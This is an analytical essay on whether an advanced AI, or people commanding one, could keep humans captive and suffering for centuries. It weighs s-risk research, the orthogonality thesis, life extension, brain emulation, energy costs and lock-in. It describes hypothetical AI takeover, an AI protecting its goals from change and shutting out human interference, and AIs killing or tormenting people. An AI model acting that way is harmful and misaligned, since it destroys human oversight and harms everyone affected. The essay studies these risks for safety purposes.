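# Could an advanced AI keep humans alive indefinitely in order to punish them?

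## What the scenario claims and what it requires

Most research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns outcomes in which everyone dies, or people survive but permanently lose control over their future. A much smaller body of work covers outcomes worse than either. In one, an AI, or a group of people who command one, gains lasting control over humans and keeps them alive for a very long time to make them suffer.

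In this definition, "a very long time" means with no planned end and, in the strict version, far longer than a human body now lasts. The controller must also keep people alive at least partly because it wants them to suffer, whether as an end in itself or as a means to something else. The definition excludes cases where conditions merely happen to be awful.

The best-known version of the scenario is Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which the magazine *IF* published in March 1967. In the story, a military supercomputer called AM becomes conscious during a third world war, kills nearly everyone and keeps five survivors alive underground for more than a century. AM acts out of hatred for humans, whom it blames for giving it enormous powers but no ability to move freely or think creatively. Ellison could stipulate life extension, total control and a grudge that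 never fades, but assessing the scenario requires asking whether each could come about in reality.

### Three outcomes that resemble it

Extinction requires far less than this scenario does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe requires no consciousness, hostility or explicit intention to harm humanity. In the usual argument, an AI pursuing some unrelated goal uses up the Earth's resources, and people die because they live there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend that prediction in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive. Both are among the most pessimistic writers on AI and have no interest in making it sound safer than it is.

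The AI in the extinction argument is indifferent to people, whereas a punishing AI would have to care about them a great deal. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI design in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He calls an AI outcome worse than the quick death of everyone a "hyperexistential risk", and uses the title of Ellison's story as his label for one kind. He argues that most simple goals imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills us. To produce the Ellison outcome, an AI must specifically want, or at least pick out, the small region of possible futures that people would consider worse than death, which makes it "a much smaller target". A good argument for extinction therefore needs further premises to support the punishment scenario.

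Suffering can also arise as a by-product. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, gives the example of an advanced AI that runs many simulations to learn about human psychology or to predict what others will do. If the simulated minds can suffer, the total suffering could be vast. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, compares this to slavery, in which slaveholders generally did not intend the suffering, apart from corporal punishment, but permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration. One way to tell such cases from the punishment scenario is to ask whether the AI would accept an equally easy, painless way to get the same result. An indifferent AI would have no reason to refuse, but a punishing AI would refuse because suffering is its goal. This test separates most cases clearly, though not all. An experiment on pain needs the pain, for example,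 yet Baumann classes harmful experiments as by-products.

An AI in control might also neglect people, leaving some alive with little food or under rules they hate, for reasons unrelated to hurting them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime as existential catastrophes alongside extinction. People could be miserable under either even if nobody intended it.

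### Suffering risks

The idea reached the research literature through the broader concept of a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is the danger that some event will cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out this concept in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and they credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote on the subject in 2013, with essentially coining the term. They objected that the older concept of existential risk groups an empty universe with one full of misery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined that concept in 2002 to cover anything that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. In Althaus and Gloor's example, a future already holds 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event fits the definition of an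 s-risk but not of an existential risk, because the number of unhappy individuals is astronomical, but they are only one in ten billion, so the future has not lost its potential.

Usage of the terms "s-risk" and "existential risk" has not settled. Daniel (2017) calls s-risks "the worst existential risks" in the subtitle of the talk *S-risks*, and Grey and Segerie also treat them as a special class of existential risk.

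Whether the scenario counts as an s-risk depends on how much suffering it involves. Althaus and Gloor require the amount to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Baumann requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which excludes even present-day animal farming, which by DiGiovanni's figures killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020. The suffering of AM's five captives falls far short of both thresholds. Whether holding all of present humanity captive would qualify depends on how long the captivity lasted.

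The punishment scenario and the s-risk overlap only partly. An s-risk requires suffering on a scale that the scenario may not reach. The category also includes much that the scenario leaves out, above all the suffering of animals and digital minds, and Baumann remarks that his own examples mostly concern those two groups. An estimate of "the probability of s-risks" is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an AI will keep people alive to punish them.

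Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental suffering arises as a by-product. Natural suffering occurs without any powerful agent, as it would if wild animals on many planets led hard lives. Agential suffering is intended by some agent, as in the punishment scenario. Baumann lists motives familiar from humans: sadism, hatred of an outgroup, the wish for retribution, and threats made in an escalating war. DiGiovanni adds causes specific to AI, such as a training process that selects for harmful preferences or an error that reverses a goal, but he also says that deliberately creating suffering "appears to be an unlikely goal for any given agent to have".

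### What it would mean for a machine to want this

An agent has a terminal goal when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental goal when it wants something because it serves another goal. For someone who saves money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal, and they would stop if they were given the house. Making humans suffer could be either kind of goal for an AI, and which kind it is determines how long the AI would continue.

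A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, but it isn't necessarily malicious. DiGiovanni points out that most goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering, so most errors in an AI's goals would not make it seek suffering. The scenario also doesn't require misalignment. Grey and Segerie distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which the system may work exactly as designed and the harmful intent belongs to the people using it. For example, a vengeful ruler could use a perfectly obedient AI to punish people in this way.

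Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final (terminal) goal. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is the standard reply to the common reassurance that a machine far more intelligent than any human would see that cruelty is pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he can still plan flawlessly around this preference. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, since a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping them.

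*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in living things to serve the organism's needs, so intelligence comes with values built in, and scenarios that assume an absolute split are "highly unrealistic". This is a fair point about which minds are likely to arise. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's thesis, because he says in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility, not that such minds would be easy to build in practice. The point is also not obviously comforting, since Bostrom thinks an evolved social species might well resent free-riders.

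*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that high capability does not guarantee any particular final goal. We therefore can't assume that a very capable AI would care about human welfare, but the thesis gives no reason to expect malice either. Bostrom opens his paper by warning against reading human passions into machines, and AM's wounded pride is a clear example. In his view, it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like dispositions. He wrote that in 2012, before developers trained large models on enormous quantities of human writing, some of it vengeful, so the warning applies less strongly to systems that learn by imitating people.

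### Spite, vengeance and deterrence

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. A generally spiteful agent has this preference towards everyone, a group-specific one towards members of some group, and a vengeful one towards those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. The paper also discusses four ways in which machine learning might select for such preferences.

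Punishing to deter is different from punishing out of vengefulness. A court that fines drivers for speeding wants slower traffic, and would be content to collect no fines if everyone slowed down. An observer may find it hard to tell the two motives apart, since both kinds of agent punish the same offences for as long as punishing is worthwhile. Macé and colleagues treat this as an unsolved practical problem. They want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they need a test that identifies spiteful systems without preventing the others from punishing.

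An agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to continue once nobody remains to deter, unless it has bound itself in advance to carry on regardless. A vengeful agent can continue, though perhaps only until it considers the offence sufficiently punished. Endless punishment therefore requires either an offence for which no punishment is enough or a spite that never depended on an offence. People have conceived of such offences, and Macé and colleagues mention belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment. They also cite a review by Jackson and others (2019), which describes evidence suggesting that people taking revenge do not consciously consider deterrence, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

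### Four conditions

For the scenario to come about, four things have to be true together.

1. **Ability.** The controller can keep people alive, and capable of suffering, for far longer than they would otherwise live.
2. **Control.** Nobody can put a stop to it. That covers outside rescuers and rival AIs, and it covers the captives too. (AM loses four of its five because it fails to prevent them from killing one another.)
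3. **Motive.** The controller wants these people to suffer, and wants it enough to spend resources on it that could serve its other goals.
4. **Persistence.** The motive lasts as long as the captivity does.

Extinction by an indifferent AI requires only something like the second condition, and only for a while, which is why most of the argument is about motive. The fourth condition is easy to overlook, and it depends on the third. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Macé and colleagues likewise expect preferences to be "stickier" than the rest of an agent's behaviour. If an AI with such goals also defeated every rival and shut out human interference, the result would be lock-in, meaning that nobody could displace its goals any more. This reasoning applies only to final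 goals. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, and he lists exceptions even for final goals, such as an agent that alters its own to become a partner others can trust. A wish to punish could plausibly last if it were a final goal, but if it only served another goal, it would last only while it was useful.

Because the conditions must hold together, the probability of the scenario is a product:

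P(scenario) = P(ability) × P(control, given ability) × P(motive, given both) × P(persistence, given all three)

As an illustration, if each factor were one in ten, their product would be one in ten thousand. Proving that any one condition cannot hold would rule out the scenario. Showing that all of them can hold together would establish only that the probability is above zero, which could mean one in a trillion or nine in ten. The scenario is possible if physics, engineering and logic permit it, but calling it likely requires evidence about what developers will build, what training will produce and who will end up in charge.

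However, a motive could arise by several routes, and the small chances of each add up. Althaus and Gloor warn that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of many things will happen. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly argues that the probability of some s-risk may be non-negligible even if every particular dystopia anyone can imagine is highly unlikely. The argument is sound, but it covers every kind of s-risk, including factory farms of digital minds, so it supports concern about s-risks in general much better than concern about this scenario. Even for s-risks as a whole, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that the likelihood is very low and much lower than that of extinction, though it concedes that this is hard to know with fewer than 50 people working explicitly on the problem.

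The scenario's likelihood is also separate from its severity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic when thinking about AI risk in general, though an improbable but very severe event can be just as worrying as a probable one. The opposite mistake is at least as tempting with this scenario, which is so dreadful and easy to picture that it can feel more probable than the evidence supports.

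## Could an AI keep people alive and captive for centuries?

An AI would need no new medicine to keep a human population captive for centuries, since the captives could have children. To keep the same individuals alive that long, it would need a way to stop their bodies from ageing or to run their minds without a body, and neither exists yet.

### Keeping a body alive

Demographers have verified only one life longer than 120 years, that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at age 122. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so even excellent care adds little time at the end of a long life.

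In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in some of the world's longest-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 unless medicine slows ageing itself. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), José Andrade and colleagues forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in the rich countries they studied will live to 100 on average.

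Both forecasts project existing trends, which a treatment for ageing would change. Such a treatment is hard to develop because ageing has many causes. Carlos López-Otín and colleagues (2023), in *Hallmarks of aging*, list twelve interacting processes, including damage to DNA, the build-up of cells that no longer divide and the exhaustion of stem cells. A treatment that dealt with most of them might add only a few decades before the rest killed the patient. The best results so far come from animals. Lisonia Gkioni and colleagues (2025) gave mice two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, and the mice lived about 30% longer. A 30% increase on Calment's record would be about 160 years, but nobody has shown that the drugs have a similar effect in people.

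Even stopping ageing completely would not make anyone immortal. If captives always had a young adult's risk of death, about one in a thousand per year, half of them would be dead after roughly 700 years. Of eight billion people, about 360,000 would be left after 10,000 years. These figures are only a rough guide, because a controller could do better by preventing accidents, infections and violence.

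No known law of nature rules out very long lives. Greenland sharks probably live for more than 250 years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 within a decade or so. He added that people who lived that long might benefit from further advances, though biology may not allow it. An AI able to take control of the world would presumably also be good at medicine, so the first two conditions are correlated. If an AI had control, the chance that it also had the ability would be much higher than one would guess from today's medicine.

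### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem of the ageing body by running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

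To build an emulation, researchers would record a living brain's activity, map its wiring and then fit a model to both. The mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose adult brain researchers have mapped in full. A 2024 map of a female fly contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. In September 2026, Google Research announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*, calling it "the largest brain map to date".

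The startup Eon Systems already claims to have gone from map to emulation. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from the graph of connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires.

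*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what scientists measured in the underlying fly brain model from what they assumed. The map supplies only the wiring and the number of contacts. Software predicted each synapse's chemical messenger from the images, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. The model is still scientifically useful for predicting which neurons carry a signal from the fly's sugar sensors to the motor neuron that extends its proboscis. When experimenters activated the predicted neurons in live flies, some predictions held and others failed.

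Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team showed that a neural network based on a worm's wiring could also drive a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. So a lifelike body is poor evidence that the software behind it works like a fly's brain. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* rejects Eon's claim outright. Even Carboncopies, which wants emulation to succeed, objected in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* and called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

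The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and that researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and puts the budget for a human map at $100 billion. Even a mouse brain is currently expensive to map. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that the human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion for a mouse.

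Data is a bigger obstacle to simulating a brain than computing power. RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but nobody has a synapse-by-synapse map of a whole mouse cortex to check it against. A wiring map would also leave out much of how the neurons behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. The Brighter Side of News's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review led by Ruohan Zhang, which found that the limit for humans is how completely scientists can measure one living person's brain. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative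 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives scientists' estimates of three to eight years for full zebrafish and fruit fly emulations and "a few decades" for a human one. These estimates come from a field that benefits from optimistic forecasts. They also describe progress by human researchers, and an advanced AI might be faster. But if the main shortage is experimental data, an AI would still need laboratories, microscopes and brains to collect it.

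### Would the copy suffer, and would it be the same person?

Even a perfect emulation might feel nothing. Functionalists, who think that a mind depends on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of, expect a faithful copy to feel what the original would have felt. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends instead on the causal structure of the physical hardware, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience, whatever program it ran. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the matter, because on either view a faithful copy would say it was in pain.

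Whether a copy would be the same person as the original is a separate dispute. A copy might wake up with all of a person's memories and be certain that it was that person. *Podremos copiar tu cerebro*, in Diario Las Américas, points out that this would leave open whether the dead original had woken up too or someone new had come into existence. On the view that a person survives only if their living brain does, the scan kills the original and whatever happens afterwards happens to someone else. The dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wonders whether the scenario could happen to them, but much less to an estimate of total suffering, since a conscious copy would be a victim whether or not it was the same person.

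In her 2013 blog post *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered how both technologies might affect criminal sentences. Life extension could turn a life sentence into several hundred years. An uploaded mind running a million times faster than normal would experience 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. Roache later added a note that she does not advocate these punishments. She also doubted that philosophers would ever settle the identity problem well enough for a court to use uploading. But a spiteful controller, unlike a court, might not care whether it was punishing the right person.

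If such speeds were possible, the AI would need to keep control for only an afternoon for the captive to experience a millennium, which would remove most of the difficulty of maintaining control for centuries. However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain in real time already strains present hardware, even with simplified neurons. A million-fold speed-up would need about a million times as much computation per second, so it would shorten the simulation without reducing the total energy it uses.

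One reader who replied to Roache expected scientists to develop life extension for reasons unrelated to punishment, which suggests that a future controller could inherit the ability. Another remarked that most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra years might be a benefit. Longer captivity is therefore not automatically worse than death, and the controller would have to make it so. A third pointed out that states have always had the means to punish more harshly and that modern ones refrain for moral reasons. New technology would remove a limit on how long punishment can last, but would not by itself create the wish to punish.

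### What it would cost

The more resources a machine controls, the less we can rely on the common reassurance that it wouldn't waste them on keeping people alive just to hurt them.

An adult turns food into heat at a rate of about 100 watts. For eight billion people:

8 × 10⁹ × 100 W = 8 × 10¹¹ W

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, so the share is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, or two parts in a million billion.

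Real captives would need much more energy than their bodies use. If they lived in sealed habitats and ate crops grown under lamps, perhaps 1% of the electricity would become food energy, so each person's food would take 10 kilowatts. Air, water, heating, medicine and guarding might take another 10 kilowatts, which alone is about four times the energy that the average person now uses for everything. To supply the total of 20 kilowatts, solar panels that are 20% efficient would have to catch 100 kilowatts of sunlight per captive. These are rough assumptions, so the table also shows the result if the total is a hundred times too low.

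| Assumption | Power per person | Eight billion people | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism only | 100 W | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| With food and habitat | 100 kW | 8 × 10¹⁴ W | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| A hundred times worse | 10 MW | 8 × 10¹⁶ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A weak AI would have too little energy to keep many people in such habitats. With one gigawatt of electricity, the output of a large power station, it could keep only 50,000 people alive, and that would leave no electricity to run the AI itself. Keeping everyone this way would take about eight times as much energy as humanity now uses. Captives who stayed on Earth and grew their own food would need far less, but the AI would still have to guard them, and a weak AI could not do that if the rest of the world opposed it.

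An AI that could collect most of the Sun's output would need about one part in 500 billion of it to keep people alive and captive. The same share of a $50,000 salary is a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Energy would no longer be a serious obstacle, but the AI might have no reason to do it.

On present hardware, emulated captives would use more electricity than biological ones. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, one emulated brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest graphics processors available in 2025. At roughly a kilowatt each, those processors would draw a few hundred times as much electricity as the biological captive in the example above. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so hardware could in principle become far more efficient.

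### What lasting control requires

Control would last only if no rival could intervene, the controller's goals survived every copy and upgrade, and repairs kept up with damage. Small yearly risks become large over centuries. If a regime has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000.

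Human rulers can rarely expect to hold power for centuries, partly because they die and their successors want other things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would remove this weakness. Software doesn't age, and a digital mind can store an exact record of its goals, make copies of itself and compare them to detect changes. They think institutions run by such minds could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They claim that this would be technologically feasible, but don't predict that it will happen.

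Much of the argument relies on redundancy. Suppose a controller keeps complete copies of itself at five sites, each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites rebuild any that are lost before the next year begins. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

The copies might not fail independently. Five copies of the same software share the same flaws, so one unforeseen bug or successful attack could disable them all. Making the copies different would reduce this danger, but it would also make them more likely to disagree about what to do. Copies around different stars would wait years for each other's messages, so a copy whose goals had drifted could become a rival before the others noticed.

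Error correction can keep a written goal intact for a very long time, but a much more capable successor might interpret it differently. The controller would then face the same alignment problem that human developers face now, which is how to make a more capable system pursue its maker's goals. It could avoid the problem by never upgrading itself. That would be safe while it had no rivals, but dangerous if a rival appeared or something went wrong that it was not capable enough to fix.

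Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-In* later gave a fuller argument. Its authors include Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had linked to. The argument is still about systems that nobody has built, and no experiment can test a claim about millions of years.

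The scenario only needs control to last for centuries, though, not millions of years. Even if no regime could last for millions of years, an AI without rivals might last for 300. Gaining control in the first place may be more uncertain, because the AI would have to defeat or absorb every other powerful AI and prevent people from building new ones. A rival that ended the captivity might only want the energy that keeps the captives alive, in which case they could die rather than be rescued.

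The argument for lock-in applies equally to benevolent and cruel goals, whether the AI acts alone or obeys a human dictator.

### Why "indefinitely" does not mean "forever"

Captivity with no planned end could last a very long time, but known physics appears to rule out its lasting forever. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably make Earth too hot for oceans in about a billion years. A capable controller could move its captives, but it would still need energy. Over its lifetime of about ten billion years, the Sun will radiate roughly 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules. If a controller could somehow store all of that and use it at the 8 × 10¹⁴ watts from the table's middle row, the supply would last about 5 × 10²¹ years, which is hundreds of billions of times the present age of the universe.

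Other stars would add to the energy supply without making it infinite, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a civilisation could think forever on a limited supply of energy by running ever more slowly and hibernating for ever longer periods. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that this would fail in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, as ours appears to do. An emulation with a fixed amount of memory can also be in only finitely many states, so if it ran for long enough it would have to repeat itself. Unless the physics is wrong, the suffering in this scenario could be vast but not infinite.

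## Would an AI indifferent to people have a reason to do it?

An AI that could easily keep people alive and suffering would still need a reason to do it, and most goals don't provide one. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems or build telescopes gains nothing from human pain. People might matter to it as a source of materials or as a threat, but tormenting them would yield no materials and would be a poor way to remove a threat.

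Most writers on the dangers of AI have long taken this view. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reported that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed accounts of superintelligence attributed the danger to indifference and dismissed the idea of hostile machines as anthropomorphic. They rejected the idea of human traits "popping into existence" in a machine. Like Bostrom's 2012 warning, these accounts predate chatbots that learn by imitating people.

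### A small target

Yudkowsky's article on hyperexistential risk gives the fullest version of the argument. He thinks that any AI powerful enough to be useful is similar to a very large number of possible designs that would kill everyone, because anything able to save the world could also destroy it if its internal limits failed. An ordinary mistake can produce one of those designs, but producing an AI that keeps people alive in torment takes a mistake and further bad luck. Such an AI needs information about what people dread in order to pick out the few outcomes they consider worse than death, and a goal such as making paperclips contains none. Yudkowsky advises keeping that information out of the goals of early AIs. He admits that designs that would torment people only seem rare, and that he is partly hoping they are.

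Keeping people alive to punish them is a tiny fraction of what an advanced AI could do, but that is reassuring only if nothing in the AI's development steers it toward that outcome. Only a tiny fraction of possible chess positions are checkmates, yet strong programs reach checkmate all the time because they are designed to seek it. Similarly, prisons are a negligible share of the ways to arrange stone and iron, but people have deliberately built thousands of them.

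If an AI's goals were drawn at random from a very wide space, it would be very unlikely to want living, suffering humans. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra binary digit needed to write down a goal halves the chance that an AI ends up with it. If describing living, suffering humans from scratch took 1,000 digits, the chance would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. But an AI that learns from human writing already has concepts of humans and suffering. If it has a million concepts, about 20 digits are enough to pick one out, and the chance of picking a particular one rises to about one in a million. Neither figure is an estimate of a real probability, but the gap between them shows how much the argument depends on where an AI's goals come from.

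A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) objects that training doesn't draw goals at random, and that developers are deliberately trying to duplicate human minds. Another replies that developers grow minds rather than build them, using a process they only partly understand, and hope that good behaviour reflects good motives. The first commenter seems right that training makes some goals more likely than others, and the second seems right that we can't yet tell which goals it has produced.

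John David Pressman, who writes about AI and is sceptical of many of Yudkowsky's arguments, gives another reason to doubt the random draw. He points out that different large models tend to learn similar internal representations, since their data describes the same world. He thinks this makes a vast range of alien minds less likely in practice. He concedes that two models could understand the world in the same way and still want different things. An AI can know exactly what people dread without caring about it, much as a historian can know a great deal about torture without wanting to inflict it. Human data therefore removes one of the two obstacles in Yudkowsky's argument, the AI's lack of information, but not the other, its lack of desire.

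Training data that describes eternal punishment might also give an AI the desire to inflict it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related possibility in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts they come across, which seems to them a human quirk. If AIs did, they write in a footnote, the AIs would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless something biased them towards the things people speak of fondly. Developers do provide such a bias by rewarding helpful answers and penalising cruel ones, but it is much harder to say how deeply this shapes an AI's preferences.

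The narrow-target argument covers only torment that an AI aims to cause. In 2017, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor called suffering risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. This doesn't directly contradict Yudkowsky, because Sotala and Gloor include suffering that arises as a by-product, which an AI could cause without aiming to.

### Would anyone survive a takeover?

Punishing people for centuries requires living people, or at least copies of them. If an AI takeover killed everyone quickly, the AI's motive would hardly matter. The scenario therefore depends partly on whether a takeover would kill everyone quickly, which has long been disputed.

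Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would kill everyone even though the universe has plenty of other resources. Earth's living things contain energy worth collecting, and Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. He also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence might build a second, and that killing them looks easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent it. This is a direct reason not to keep people captive, though it seems weak for an AI that has already defeated humanity. One commenter replies that several superintelligent guards per human would use little energy even compared with the human body.

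In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, mostly because keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by something like a month. He argues that even a tiny preference about human survival would outweigh the small gain from killing everyone. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people nearer to 50% than 99%, and thinks those deaths would more likely come from wars between AIs or a weak AI's struggle to win than from complete indifference.

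Yudkowsky's answer, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), is that a low price is not a reason to pay. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Asking an AI to leave us that much is like asking Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77:

$170 × 10⁹ × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

In Yudkowsky's analogy, Arnault refuses to give up even a tiny share of his wealth. Captives in sealed habitats would need only about a two-hundredth of that share of an AI's resources, based on the rough figures used earlier for food and habitat, but needing so little wouldn't give the AI a reason to keep them. Christiano's argument requires the AI to care about people at least slightly, and Yudkowsky's analogy doesn't show that it won't.

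Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. He thought it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these give a chance of about 70% (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he attributed about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered.

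He called the notes low-effort and very speculative, and he revised his inputs when others challenged them. In a later comment, he gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spare us for their own reasons, and relied more on the possibility that someone else would give them something in return for sparing us. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%.

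One objection under Greenblatt's post is that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still spend nothing on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all their fruit money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans, other things being equal, and still choose an extra galaxy over us every time. Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of caring that makes an agent give up small amounts of resources whenever the need comes up, as when people leave a weaker group alone although its land would be useful. Humans often care in that way. Whether an AI would depends on how its motives are built, which is an open question that more precise estimates of the resources involved won't answer.

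Some of the disagreement is about words. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace us with a version it likes better, which he doesn't count as survival. Greenblatt counts some things that happen to living people as "death", such as forced changes to the mind that the victim would consider as bad as dying or worse. He says other fates worse than death are also possible, but gives no number for them. So the roughly 50% he estimates would survive shouldn't all be treated as potential victims, and some of the other half could still be alive.

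If keeping people alive takes so few resources that a slightly kind AI could save them, a slightly malicious AI could also keep them alive to torment them. Christiano says that tiny preferences matter in either direction, and he lists among the possible reasons for killing us that AIs "may just not like humans very much". We can't infer which attitude is more common from how few resources either would require.

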